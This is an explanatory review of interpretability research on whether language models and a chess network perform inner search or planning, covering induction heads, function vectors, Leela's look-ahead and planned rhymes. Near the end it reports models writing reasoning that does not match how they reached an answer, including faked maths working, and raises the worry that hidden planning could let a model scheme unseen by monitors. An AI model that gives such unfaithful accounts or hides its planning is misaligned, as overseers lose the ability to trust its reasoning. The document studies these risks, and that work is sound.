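If all three hold, in-context learning provides no evidence of inner search. That would be reassuring because, as the forum post *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* notes, in-context learning could be more alarming if it resembled mesa-optimization.

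### Who holds which view

Olsson and colleagues proposed a version of the first premise that includes heads matching similar items. They reported no evidence of a mesa-optimizer but did not conclude that there was none, so the full argument goes further than they did.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, describe two competing theories of in-context learning. In the first, the model uses pattern-matching heuristics that it acquired in training and that depend closely on its training data. They include here the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, the random-label experiments of Min and colleagues, and the work on function vectors and task vectors. Including the vector work is debatable, since Hendel and colleagues left open how a task vector forms. In the second theory, in-context learning is learned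 optimization, as von Oswald and colleagues found in small networks.

Anwar and colleagues see limits in both theories and do not choose between them. They object that the pattern-matching accounts explain only learning from demonstrations, although models also learn from other material in the prompt, such as feedback during a conversation. They add that the evidence for optimization comes mostly from simple problems such as regression.

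The Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* comes closest to the deflationary view. Its author, Blaine, describes few-shot prompting as "mostly one of problem identification and recall". After the question "What is the capital of Germany?", a model could plausibly continue with "Berlin", more quiz questions, or a comment about geography. Earlier questions with answers indicate that an answer should come next, and the model has already learned the capital in training. Regression prompts don't have this ambiguity. It is also hard to see how gradient descent could produce "Berlin" unless the model first turned the question into a numerical problem. Blaine allows that a large model might fit something internally when continuing a list of number pairs.

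### The premises and the mechanisms

If "induction-type heads" means only literal induction heads, the first premise is probably false for few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing these heads from such models lowers accuracy only slightly if the strongest function vector (FV) heads are kept. The premise is better supported for the token-loss difference. A broader definition also includes heads that match similar items, copy meanings or predict abstract roles. It may include FV heads as well, if these turn out to be symbolic induction heads. The premise could be true under this definition, but the ablation studies have not measured how much all these heads contribute together.

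The second premise is true of literal heads by definition, but it is harder to defend for heads that do more. Suppose that B follows A in one kind of passage and C follows A in another. A basic induction head finds both precedents and cannot choose between them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested sequences in which the likely successor depended on the context, including some in which the contexts were grouped into larger contexts. Some heads learned to attend to the successor from the right context. These heads still copy, but the model must first identify the context.

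Other heads fit the description less well. In off-by-one addition, the function induction heads pass on "+1", which is not written in the prompt. FV heads convey a task that later layers have to apply to the query. If "match and copy" were defined broadly enough to cover these cases, it would describe every attention head, since they all compare vectors and move information. The premise would then not restrict what the network can compute.

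The argument therefore uses "induction-type heads" in two senses. The premise that these heads do most in-context learning is plausible only if the term covers the whole family, while the premise that they just match and copy is plausible only if it means the literal kind.

The third premise concerns single heads, while the conclusion concerns the whole network. A conventional chess program searches, even though it consists of additions, comparisons and memory lookups, none of which is a search. Similarly, even if each head performs a lookup, the network may still search.

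The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that good few-shot performance is not by itself evidence of search. Mechanisms that involve no known search can produce much of that performance.

### Three criteria

To find out whether a mechanism searches, we can ask whether the network represents several candidates, whether it scores them against an objective, and whether the score decides the output. The main mechanisms compare as follows:

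| Mechanism | Several candidates? | Scored against an objective? | Does the score decide the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy induction | Yes, earlier items in the prompt | Only by similarity to the current item | Yes, as weights in an average |
| Function vectors | Sometimes, in ambiguous prompts | No known scoring step | Unknown, though the vector affects the output |
| Symbolic induction | No evidence of several at once | No, the heads match on place | No score, the variable points to the item to copy |
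| In-context gradient descent | No, one fit at a time | Yes, by error on the demonstrations | Yes, the error determines the next adjustment |

No row has a plain "yes" in all three columns. Fuzzy induction comes close, but similarity is a weak objective because an earlier case can closely match the current one and still supply a bad answer, such as "cold" for "big".

For function vectors, the best evidence that the model considers several candidates is the ambiguous "North Korea" prompt, which made two tasks active at once. The experiment did not test what determines which task the model performs. Gradient descent has an objective but no set of candidates to choose from, and a single layer of linear attention does not represent that objective.

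Cancellation in the algebra model is a better candidate for inner search. The network takes the letters it has seen in a group and removes those that the known facts rule out. This meets the criteria for a search, because there are several possible letters, the network applies a pass-or-fail test to each, and changing the set of letters changed the answer as predicted. It is a very small search, though, with a single step over a handful of letters, in a four-layer network that was trained on this task throughout.

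### The case for a limited search and the case against

Selecting among known tasks may already be a limited search. The strongest example is Gibson and colleagues' small network, which retrieves one of its stored Markov chains. The stored chains are the candidates, and each chain's score is its probability given the sequence so far. Replacing the vector that holds these probabilities changes the prediction, so the scores determine the output. If language models recognize tasks in a similar way, much of few-shot learning would meet all three criteria. The criteria don't require a network to examine its candidates one at a time.

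Anwar and colleagues cite a proof by Bai and colleagues that a single transformer can in principle choose between learning algorithms, not just tasks, depending on the prompt. For example, it could use one kind of regression for numbers and another for categories. But training may not produce such a transformer.

The opposing view is that a fixed sequence of lookups is not search, however abstract the things it looks up. In a coin sorter, for example, coins roll past holes of increasing size and drop through the first one that fits. The sorter has several candidate holes, a test and a result that depends on the test, but it does not search, because its designer set the size and order of the holes in advance. On this view, training likewise fixed the network's stored chains and how much each piece of evidence counts for them, and the network only adds up vectors when it runs.

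In a related objection, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be doing principled reasoning by itself. A fixed time per token limits the size of a search but still allows a small one. For example, a program that always examines ten moves and three replies to each takes constant time. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), who cite the argument in *What's the plan?*, reply that models may plan in simpler, heuristic ways, as people do when they speak.

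The coin sorter is harder to answer because it shows that the three criteria are too easy to meet if any comparison counts as scoring. Whether to call a weighted lookup a limited search is then largely a matter of definition. But there is still an important difference between a system that only compares the present case with stored ones and one that works out what would follow from a choice. The second must represent something that has not happened yet, and that representation must affect what the system does now, both of which experiments can test.

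### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external program for searching through possible moves. The paper tests only the network, a 15-layer transformer that takes in a position and proposes a move in one forward pass. The network treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

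They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, although the rook moves there only on the third move. (Each player's turn counts as one move here.)

For activation patching, they made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then inserted activations from the altered position into the normal run, one square at a time. In other experiments they blocked attention between particular squares. The effects on the log odds of the correct first move were:

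| Intervention | Reduction in log odds |
|---|---|
| Patch the square of the third move, in layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Patch whichever other square has the largest effect, in layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
| Block one head's attention from the first move's square to the third move's | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Hide the third move's consequences from heads that follow that piece's moves | At least 1.5 in 60% of longer puzzles |

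The second row excludes the first move's own square and the square the experimenters altered. A reduction of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, and a reduction of 1.5 lowers it from 50% to 18%.

The result for the single head is striking because the intervention sets only one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. The head attends to the square of a later move and carries information from it to the square of the first move. On its own, this is retrieval, much like what an induction head does, but here it is part of how the network looks ahead.

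Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the third move's destination from Leela's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Search requires comparing alternatives, so looking ahead along one line of play is not enough. Jenner and colleagues make this distinction and say they did not test for comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested for it with 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good lines of play. Leela gave the first move of each line a probability of around one half. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often made Leela favour the other line's first move. So the network represents both candidates, and later moves in each line affect the choice between them.

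This is the best evidence of inner search among these experiments, but it does not isolate the step that scores the two lines. Cruz concedes that the apparent search might be sophisticated pattern matching. The key head responded to particular arrangements of squares, whether they came early or late in a sequence of moves, and Leela seemed to have separate mechanisms for positions that lead to checkmate.

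A network can also look ahead correctly without using the result in its final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded Leela's top move after every layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The tests of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, so look-ahead was still working. But 87% of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

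In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's separate output for estimating who will win also rated the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela chose. On the third criterion, the result of a search can therefore influence a network's output without determining it. Similarly, in the language model experiment, the middle layers favoured "dog" but the upper layers changed the answer to "cat".

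### Planned words in language models

Look-ahead in a language model would mean that a word the model has yet to write affects the words before it. Rhyme is a convenient test because the position of the rhyming word is known in advance. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which was about a carrot and ended in "grab it". Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

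The researchers broke down the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each stand for roughly one concept. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude changed both the last word and the words before it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, often after building a sentence that led up to it.

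This goes beyond what experiments with function vectors show. Inserting an antonym vector changes the model's next answer, which shows that the activation conveys which task to perform. It does not show that the model represents any later word, because the model writes nothing before the answer that such a word could influence. Inserting "rabbit" provides evidence of planning because it also changed the words leading up to the last word of the line. If it had changed only the last word, its effect would have been like that of a function vector with a delay.

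"Rabbit" and "habit" also look like two candidates, but the team did not identify an objective that scores them. The evidence is further limited because the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

Maar and colleagues therefore devised a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines that ended in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

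They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model complete the shortened line. In every model, the completions had the intended rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer contained the word to rhyme with. The earlier words of the second line had therefore made the rhyme more likely. The rates for lines written under steering were close to those for ordinary lines.

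In four couplets, two attention heads in Gemma2 9B accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect that steering had on the next word. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line but contribute mainly near the end of the second, and later MLP layers turn the information they carry into particular words. FV heads and the layers after them divide the work in a similar way, so a plan can evidently reach the output through the same kinds of components as a demonstrated task.

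Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. A representation of a future word counts as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the text leading up to that word to suit it (backward planning). Reading a future word from a model's activations is not enough. For example, if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its future tokens are easy to predict even though counting requires no plan.

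The simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Disabling the features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely. In examples where a model had failed, amplifying these features to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely. Neither intervention had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

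The feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two have similar vectors. To check, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features so that only this direct route remained. The effects became much weaker, so the planned noun works partly through intermediate features that select the article.

Maar and colleagues found the same kind of influence when they steered models towards a different answer to a question. In all 23 models, the article changed before the noun appeared. But this look-ahead covers a very short distance and involves only one planned noun, with no sign of a comparison between several.

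The two studies disagree over a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering changed the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seemed to start the second line with little planning. Near its end, they attended back to the first line and retrieved the sound they had to match.

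Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, and even a slight influence can pass that test. Hanna and Ameisen compared two lines while the steering was still on. If steering produces the rhyme after either line, it can hide a small effect of the lines' wording. The results are compatible if most open models shape a line only weakly towards its rhyme and retrieve the sound when the rhyming word is due. That mechanism would be closer to induction than to the planning in Claude.

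Probes give some support for early preparation in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the coming rhyme is concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and is harder to read from the words that follow. It appears at the line break only in larger models. These results show that the information is available, but not that the model uses it, by Hanna and Ameisen's standard.

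Nearly all of this evidence comes from rhyme and grammar, which may reflect the methods more than the models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an exhaustive search of small models for other domains where planning could be found. Rhyme sounds had distinct features, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web, but types in computer code and cooking vocabulary did not. The models may still plan when they write code or recipes, in ways these tools cannot detect.

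### Written search and agency

A language model can also search by writing, for example by listing several chess moves, describing the likely reply to each and picking the move that turns out best. Maar and colleagues call planning *implicit* when the plan exists only in hidden activations and *explicit* when it is part of the model's output.

Written search can meet all three criteria even if no single forward pass contains a search. The text holds the candidates and their scores, and each pass only has to continue it. The limit on time per token also matters less, because the model can write more tokens. The deflationary argument therefore applies only to single forward passes, not to a whole system that writes out its reasoning. However, a well-reasoned text does not show that the network searches before it writes.

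The written version may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote explanations that justified it. Maar and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning, with the answer fixed first and the steps chosen to lead there. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* likewise connects Claude's rhymes to its faked working in a maths problem. Such text may look like a search, but it fails the third criterion because the written reasoning does not determine the answer. Hanna and Ameisen see a safety risk in hidden planning, since a model could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning.

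A system that does either kind of search is an agent only if it also has a goal that persists across situations, so that it works towards the same outcome when its circumstances change. Fitting a line to the numbers in a prompt ends with that prompt, and a plan for a rhyme ends with the verse. Leela comes closer, since it prefers winning moves on any board, but the only outcomes it represents are chess positions. Conversely, a system might pursue a lasting goal through trained habits, without comparing options.

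Evidence of agency would therefore require finding a representation that steers behaviour towards the same end across many situations. None of the experiments on rhymes, articles or chess puzzles tested for one. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may never show up in a single word, so they suggest tracing broader actions back through the network, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Few researchers have tried this, and open work of this kind on models with more than 8 billion parameters is still rare.
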